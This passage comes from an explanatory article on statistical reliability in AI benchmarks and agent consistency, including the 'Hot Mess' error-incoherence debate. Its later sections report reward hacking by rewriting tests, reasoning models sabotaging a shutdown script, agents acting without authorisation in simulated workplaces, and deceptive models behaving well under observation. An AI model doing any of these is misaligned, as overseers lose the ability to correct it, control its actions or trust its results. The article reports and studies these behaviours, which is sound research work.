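Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a precise score with less computation. In Miller's example, a model's probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the mean within-question variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4. A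 single run's score is therefore as noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise.

The average score can change too. If the probabilities range from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at a temperature of 0. Wang found a similar trade-off in real data from CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. The total variation was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but it came mostly from differences between questions at 0.2 and mostly from differences between runs at 0.8.

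If a multiple-choice answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score. This removes the within-question variance entirely, so one run gives the same benefit as unlimited runs. The method doesn't work for models that reason at length, or for services that don't provide token probabilities.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

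Most people look at a benchmark score to see whether one model is better than another. When both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison subtracts their scores question by question and then averages the differences. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two models find the same questions easy.

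Suppose model A is the one from the 100-question example, and model B is identical except that its chance of success on each of the 20 middling questions is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Model B's average score is then 63%, 4 points higher than model A's. The table gives the standard error of that difference for new questions of the same kind.

| Method | 1 run per question | 10 runs per question |
|---|---|---|
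| Comparing the two averages | 6.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Paired comparison | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |

The 4-point difference becomes clear only when pairing and repetition are combined. Pairing removes most of the between-question variance, and repetition can reduce the remaining variance, which comes mainly from the runs. The ceiling Zhou and colleagues measured on the benefit of repetition applies to a single model's score, not to a paired comparison.

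Wang, a researcher at Meta, found this pattern in real results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points when comparing their average scores from a single run each. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

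The gain can be even larger for two versions of the same model. Wang compared two methods of training the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for reading other people's results. When each model has answered each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is roughly the same as the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). For models that score around 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

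The rule is useful for leaderboards such as APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The next four models score between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a margin of a little over 6 points. If these are 95% intervals, a lead has to be about 6 points to be convincing. Fable 5 is clearly first, but the order of the next four could be chance. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal, so question-by-question results might separate some of them.

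Even with pairing, some models can't be ranked reliably. Zhou and colleagues made paired comparisons, using all five runs, between each of their 16 models and the next one down. In 12 of the 15 pairs, they couldn't establish at the 95% level which model was better. They couldn't separate the top three, or GPT-4.1 from its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini. The test had only 99 problems, and at a low temperature more of the variation comes from the questions, and repeated runs can't reduce that part. Neighbours in a ranking are also bound to have similar scores. The ranking as a whole was more informative than those 12 pairs suggest, since for all but one model the range of plausible ranks covered only two to four places.

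A difference in scores can also depend on choices whose effects don't average out over repeated runs. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a system of five cooperating agents that answers questions from Korean policy reports, and compared it with a simpler system that retrieves passages and answers from them. They used 100 questions, repeated the runs and paired the results. The five-agent system scored 0.226 higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 2, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.344.

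The correctness advantage of Khoeurn and colleagues' system was only 0.060, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200. It became negative when the grader saw only the final answers (−0.010) and when a different model wrote the answers (−0.118). Khoeurn and colleagues conclude that their system gives fuller answers rather than more correct ones. A single run with one grader might have supported a stronger claim.

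### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat every question as a separate draw from the pool, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong together, so the test provides less evidence than 9,622 unrelated questions would. If every question about a passage always got the same score, the test would provide no more evidence than 588 unrelated questions.

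Clustered standard errors correct for this. For each pair of questions in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the variance. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same.

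Miller calculated the standard error both ways for Anthropic models. On DROP, it roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Repeated runs of one question are also a group, which is easy to forget. In the 100-question example, ten runs produce 1,000 answers. Treating them as 1,000 separate questions gives a standard error of 1.6 points, when the correct figure is 4.0 for new questions and 0.9 for the same ones. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs in their own data made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. The remedy is to average each question's runs, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

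### What developers and official evaluators report

In 2024, Miller wrote that error bars were noticeably absent from most reports of question-and-answer tests. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included them, but Miller judged the intervals probably too narrow for reading tests, because they ignored the grouping of questions. Wang criticises the same intervals as too wide for comparing models, because they did not pair the models' results on each question. Wang also criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for agents, for publishing intervals that cover only the variation between runs. Such intervals are too narrow for any claim about tasks outside the set.

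The handling of run-to-run variation still differs between benchmarks within a single document. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic averaged results over five trials for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and MILU, a test in Indian languages and English. It gave 95% intervals for HealthBench but not for MILU. For GMMLU, a general knowledge test in 42 languages, it reported a single trial.

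A single trial of GMMLU may be enough to make run-to-run variation negligible. The original English test has about 14,000 questions, so one trial contains more than half a million answers if Anthropic used the full set in every language. But the same questions recur in each language, so a confidence interval for new questions would need the correction for groups. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% and its predecessor 93.6%. Without a confidence interval for the difference, readers can't tell how much of that gain would carry over to other questions.

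The same report shows that scoring rules can matter as much as chance. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, Anthropic's figures for two older models were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard counted an attempt as a failure if the testing software produced no record (8 of 324 attempts for one model and 11 of 324 for the other), while Anthropic left those attempts out. The remaining difference was within the noise between runs.

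Government bodies have begun to recommend repeated runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, sets out good practice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises them to calculate in advance how many questions a test needs, run each question several times, record how many runs they used, and report standard errors or intervals. The guidance builds on a draft that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and opened for public comment until 31 March 2026.

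Keller and colleagues also recommend that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are measuring. They propose a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. In tests with 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The international guidance sets no minimum number of runs. It calls for evaluators to balance the number against their budget, and leaves open which practices to prioritize when they can't afford them all.

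## Does a model that succeeds once succeed every time?

A model that succeeds at a task once often fails at it in another run. Averaging over repeated runs makes a benchmark score more precise, but the average doesn't show how often a task succeeds in one run and fails in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. A more precise average wouldn't stop customers with identical cases from getting different decisions.

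### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe success over k runs of the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 75% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent run, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 42%. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average of that chance over its tasks, where k is the number of runs.

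Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to work every time, such as those that deal with customers. One success is enough when, for example, a programmer can generate ten fixes for a bug and keep one that passes the tests. But pass@k is useful only when someone can tell which run succeeded.

Agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures. The three agents below all succeed in 90% of runs.

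| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and with probability 0.8 on the rest | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and highest when it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. The
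 second kind of agent is also the easiest to manage, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

Testers usually estimate pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k runs, from more than k runs. If a model succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.48, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

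*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. These pass^20 figures come from raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure still counts as 0.36 of a success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, yet its reported pass^20 is 11.75%.

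Strong models can have a wide gap too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1% for Claude Opus 5 with one of the two agent programs tested, though on only 17 tasks.

An agent can have a low pass^k and still be consistent, if it fails the same tasks every time. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, mostly because the same failures recurred in every attempt. In another category, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either passed all three attempts at a task or failed all three. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore a better sign of inconsistency than pass^k alone.

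### Results, actions and costs

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured consistency in more detail. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service and was cut to 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

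Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. Dividing it by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Outcome consistency is the same for success rates of p and 1 − p, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7% of runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The most accurate succeeds in 80.0% and scores 0.85, while one that succeeds in 50.3% scores only 0.55. Outcome consistency therefore needs to be interpreted alongside accuracy.

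Scoring agents on only five runs also makes them look somewhat steadier than they are. If every result were a coin flip, the true score would be 0, but the expected score would be 0.2 because the five flips would sometimes agree by luck. The Princeton researchers chose to describe the observed runs without correcting for this. An earlier version of the formula erred in the other direction, giving 0 to every task whose runs weren't unanimous, until four readers reported the mistake.

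Two runs can reach the same result in different ways, which matters to anyone auditing them. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs and, separately, the order of the actions. Suppose one run searches, opens a file, calculates and answers, while another opens the file before searching. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. They score 0.5 on the second, because turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits.

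All 15 agents in the tracker were more consistent in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to unstable planning. But part of the gap probably comes from the measures themselves, because a different mix of actions also changes the sequence, whereas actions can be reordered without changing the mix.

For costs, the measure uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Princeton calculates it for money, time, calls to the model, number of actions, errors and delay per call, takes the average, and converts it to a score:

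exp(−average coefficient of variation)

A score of 0.82 means that an agent's use of resources varied between runs by an average of 20% of the mean. The agents scored between 0.68 and 0.81, so their use typically varied by about 20% to 40% of the mean, which makes it hard to set a budget for a single task.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score that combines an agent's consistency, its robustness, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Robustness covers rephrased instructions, technical faults and changes in data formats. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

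Some of that lag may come from the formula. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on every task has the same outcome consistency, 0.36, as one that succeeds with probability 0.8, so accuracy could quadruple without changing the score. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, but smaller models may instead fail more predictably. Plotting pass^k against release date would avoid this problem.

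*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a very different pattern in agents that diagnose the causes of software failures. The share of cases solved in at least one of three runs was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the stronger model, Sol, than with the weaker one, Luna. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The stronger model therefore improved mainly by repeating successes that the weaker one had achieved only occasionally. The study covers one kind of task and two models, so it doesn't overturn the Princeton result, but it is evidence against a general rule that capability and consistency improve separately.

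Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that the remaining failures matter more when nobody checks the work. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases can be useful to a programmer who reviews its suggestions, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in a system that changes a database unattended.

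### Why computer-use agents fail on the second try

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, to study agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others.

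Removing randomness from the models did not make their results fully consistent. The researchers ran three smaller open models at temperature 0, with software that prevents other users' requests from affecting the result. The rate of success in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still had a higher success rate in a single run than pass^3. The two rates would have been equal if nothing had varied, so the remaining differences presumably came from the computer the models were operating, for example from small changes in what was on the screen.

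A separate test supports that explanation. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, though that could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's score hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped more than determinism. The researchers rewrote each task to state what counted as success, drawing on the program that graded it.

| Model | Single run, before → after | pass^3, before → after |
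|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

For GPT-5, most of this gain is a higher success rate rather than steadier behaviour. Its gap between single-run success and pass^3 narrowed only from 12.2 to 10.5 points, while Claude's narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 and Kimi's widened. The rewritten instructions also contained information an ordinary user might not think to provide.

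Letting the agent retry with feedback on what had gone wrong worked even better. With up to five retries, pass^3 reached 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. The feedback came from a simulated user who could see the grading results, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of normal performance.

The researchers also gave agents a plan based on their earlier successes and failures. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell at first, then recovered most of the loss. Agents can evidently become more consistent by using experience from earlier runs, but a poor summary of that experience can make them worse.

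### Easy questions, asked again and reworded

Agents can go wrong at many steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models are consistent on single questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The variants may change the names, layout or details, and can have different answers. The Google team asked 18 models every question six times.

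The strictest score, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four questions, or 16 in all.

| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | Four answers to all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

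The drop between the first two columns comes from repetition alone. For the five best models, repetition lowered the average from 96.9% to 95.5%. Requiring all four questions to be right lowered it much further, to 85.8%.

Originals and variants were about equally hard, but four questions give a model more chances to fail than one, so that larger drop doesn't mean that rewording confused the models. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions were unrelated, its 93.8% would fall to 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%. When a leading model failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions.

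Repetition matters more than the first drop suggests, because a wrong answer to any of the four questions in a single run fails the whole family. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest to questions it got right only sometimes. The split varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall comes almost entirely from about 11 questions that it got wrong nearly every time, while GPT-6 Luna's answers varied a lot between runs.

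The paper's main measure, the "Family Reliability Gap", combines these causes. It compares the chance of getting all 16 answers right with the chance of getting at least one right. If a model always answers three questions in a family of four correctly and always misses the fourth, the gap is 100 points, even though its results don't vary from run to run.

More reasoning made some models more consistent. When GPT-6.2 Astra went from low to very high reasoning effort, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four tries (pass@4) stayed at 97.9%, while the share it answered correctly all four times (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, higher effort raised family pass^4 by 42 points on maths and rule-following, but by only 3 on questions about images.

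These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the team didn't test them on the variants or ask them the same question again. Four people tried each original question once, and their answers to the questions in the final test were right 90.8% of the time. Someone with a 90.8% chance of answering each of four unrelated questions correctly would get all four right only 68% of the time.

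### When variety is useful

Consistency is a poor goal for some uses. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. They also note that an agent that can try different routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle, and they suggest leaving consistency of actions out of the score where that flexibility matters.

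Models that stand in for human survey respondents need to vary their answers about as much as people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests such models. When a question was reworded, people agreed with their own earlier answers about 85% of the time. A model called Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models did so every time. Scout also repeated its answers to identically worded questions more often than people did. The benchmark therefore gives higher scores for matching the human level of agreement than for maximising it.

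When searching for solutions, variety can be more useful than consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same 30% of problems, and another has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each run. After ten runs, the first has still solved 30% of the problems, while the second has solved about 97% at least once. If solutions can be checked reliably, for example by a program that verifies proofs, the second agent is much better.

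*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k can justify training a model to repeat the solutions it already finds some of the time. It also warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the model will perform after training.

A checker can turn variable runs into a consistent service. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^8 of only 6%. If the system makes five attempts at each request and returns one that passes a perfect check, it succeeds 99.8% of the time, and its pass^8 rises to 98%. This works for computer code that can be tested before anyone uses it, but not for refunds, because each attempt could send the customer money.

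## Are a model's failures erratic or systematic?

A model's failures are usually both erratic and systematic, in a mix that depends on the model, the task and the method of measurement. Suppose an agent processes the same invoice in 20 separate runs and pays the wrong account in eight of them. The failures look erratic if the eight payments go to eight different accounts, and systematic if they all go to the same one. A systematic failure like this may mean the agent is pursuing an aim that nobody intended, but it could also come from a misread digit.

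Comparing runs exposes only the mistakes that vary from run to run. Developers also judge whether failures are erratic or systematic when they assess a model's risks. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected customers, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals".

Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous assume that a highly capable system would consistently pursue one goal, even a wrong one. In a well-known example, an AI told to maximise paperclip production covers the Earth in factories. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption, noting that humans are intelligent but also "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior". In a small survey, four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more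 ranked it by how consistently each entity pursues its goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence about AI, but the idea led to measurements on real models.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Those measurements use a standard piece of statistics. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely single answers spread around that average. Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long and a model estimates 108 metres in one run and 112 in another. The squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. The average estimate is 110, so the squared bias is 100. Each estimate is 2 metres from the average, so the variance is 4. The two parts add up to the total:

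error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance/error

Here the value is 4/104, or about 0.04. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter.

For multiple-choice questions, each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions. Both always get the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong, so both score 70%. The right option on those 30 is A. One model always picks B, while the other picks B, C or D with equal probability.

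| On each failed question | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scatters over B, C and D | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |

The second model's error-incoherence is well below 1 because it still misses the right option every time.

If a task is pass or fail and a run succeeds with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence on a single task equals the success rate. Over many tasks, it is the probability that a new run would succeed on the task where a randomly chosen failure occurred. Error-incoherence therefore distinguishes a model that succeeds nine times in ten (0.9) from one that succeeds one time in ten (0.1), although both have the same variance (0.09).

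### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They tested the models on GPQA's science questions, MMLU's general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench Verified's coding tasks, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as the model's attitude to being disconnected. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

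The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they ran ten prompts with different worked examples three times each, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in wording. On the coding and safety tests, they repeated the same input. They scored each automated test in the coding tasks separately as pass or fail.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions an agent took, for every task and model. Harder questions could explain this, since models reason longer about them. The researchers therefore split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence.

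Setting a model to reason more improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So a higher reasoning setting isn't a warning sign, unlike a run that happens to go on longer than usual.

Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged, so it should reduce error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues found that it did when they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, with a probability for each option, and averaged those probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. For the scattering model in the table, averaging eight runs would cut the variance from 2/3 to 1/12 and error-incoherence from 0.33 to 0.06, but the average would still be wrong. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions can be irreversible.

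The effect of model size on error-incoherence varied with question difficulty and model family. The researchers ranked the difficulty of the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the easiest group of questions, but higher error-incoherence on the hardest. On the hardest group, error-incoherence also tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3 family.

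### Do larger models become more erratic?

In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper selectively emphasised upward trends. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions. One of the study's authors replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence. Those two were the survey of opinions and an experiment with very small networks, neither of which measured ordinary language models.

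The experiment trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to copy a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. RobertM answers that the smaller networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is different from pursuing another target. The author replied that trends measured in small systems often extend to large ones, and predict their behaviour better than thought experiments do. That may be true of the overall error, but going from a network that misses the lowest point to a model with goals of its own is a larger extrapolation.

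A later reanalysis found a more basic problem. For the comparisons by model size, the study used a version of the decomposition based on logarithms. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that over a whole test this version comes out at roughly

(answers that differ from the model's most frequent answer)/(answers that are wrong)

If the most frequent answer to a question is right, the two counts are equal and the result is 1, even if the model rarely errs. Graham and colleagues used the study's own code and found that a model scores 1.000 if it is right eight times out of nine, and 0.125 if it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine.

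The ratio can therefore rise while a model becomes steadier. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 5 |
| Questions answered correctly in most runs | 20 (8 runs in 10) | 20 (9 runs in 10) |
| Questions answered correctly every time | 40 | 75 |
| Answers that differ from the most frequent one | 40 | 20 |
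| Wrong answers | 440 | 70 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The stronger model departs from its usual answer half as often, but its error-incoherence is three times as high, because it has stopped making most of the repeated errors.

Graham and colleagues also applied four measures to the study's raw data: the entropy of the answers, how often two runs disagree, how often a run's answer differs from the most frequent one, and how often a model incorrectly answers a question it usually gets right. On both the hardest fifth of MMLU and GPQA, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families.

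Error-incoherence still describes a model's remaining errors, and a larger share of the stronger model's errors is erratic. But "larger models are more incoherent" suggests that larger models have become less steady, when in the same data they are steadier.

### Is the effect of longer reasoning real?

The result about length has held up better. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, proposes that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear no matter who answered them. That would weaken any claim about what long reasoning does to a model, but an overseer could still expect longer runs to produce more varied mistakes.

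Under the pass-or-fail formula, error-incoherence on a single task equals the success rate, so making the task harder lowers it. The formula therefore doesn't support the objection, made by a commenter on RobertM's post, that the result is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions than usual scored about the same as shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence, which means their failures were less concentrated on the same tests.

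Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. They did not test this explanation.

### Accidents or wrong goals?

In the study's most disputed claim, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still see a problem with goals that people did train for but chose badly. They therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in ways its developers did not intend.

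After the criticism, one author agreed that the text overstated some implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, since the study measured only whether errors match across runs. Another apologised for the hastily written blog post. The revised post describes the results as "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence", and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

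Even the softer claim depends on what counts as the right answer, because bias can only be measured against a chosen target. Suppose training rewards a coding agent for passing tests, and the agent learns to rewrite them. It makes no errors if the target is passing the tests, but if the target is what the programmer wanted, its error is almost entirely bias. The paper acknowledges this by splitting bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. It treats the second gap as negligible in its own experiments, but warns that it could dominate where developers specify the objective badly.

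Bias is also poor evidence of an aim. A model that gives the same wrong year for a bridge in every run has pure bias, but it has probably just learned a false fact. Unclear instructions can also cause consistent failures that look like an aim. Graham and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which reasoning models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

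Variation between runs doesn't rule out a consistent goal. Another commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A skilled poker player, for example, bluffs unpredictably but is always trying to win. An agent with an unintended goal might reach it by a different route in each run, and a test that compared only the routes would find only variation.

The share of error due to variance also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so that nearly all its error is variance, and asks why that should reassure anyone about its goals. One of the study's authors replied that this would be a much better position, because bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across copies of the model or over time. This is a reasonable point about coordination, since a thousand copies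 that err in different directions are easier to contain than a thousand that err in the same direction. But the calculation measures distance from the right answer, not harm, and one rare, deliberate act could do more harm than thousands of accidental errors. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) had already suggested asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment.

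### When the systematic failure is rare

A model can behave well on almost every task and still fail reliably in one unusual situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated workplaces in which agents misbehave, then ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, while the other models did so in 2 to 13 runs.

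If the right behaviour counts as a pass, Gemini's error-incoherence in this scenario is 0.05. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7, which acted without authorisation twice, is 0.90. The same act is therefore almost entirely bias in Gemini but mostly variance in Opus 4.7. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario to provoke particular models, including Gemini.

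Such a failure would barely change an average over ordinary tasks. Suppose the situation arises once in 10,000 tasks, and the model makes erratic mistakes on 5% of the rest. There would be about 500 erratic mistakes for every unauthorised act, so error-incoherence would be almost the same as if the act never happened.

RobertM complains that the study basically assumes away deceptive models, which behave well under observation while pursuing some other goal, and that such models would look friendly but incoherent during testing. A co-author replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which is bias by definition. That is true only if the test includes the situations in which the model acts on its goal, and benchmarks of science questions and software bugs probably don't.

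### Evidence from other agents and newer models

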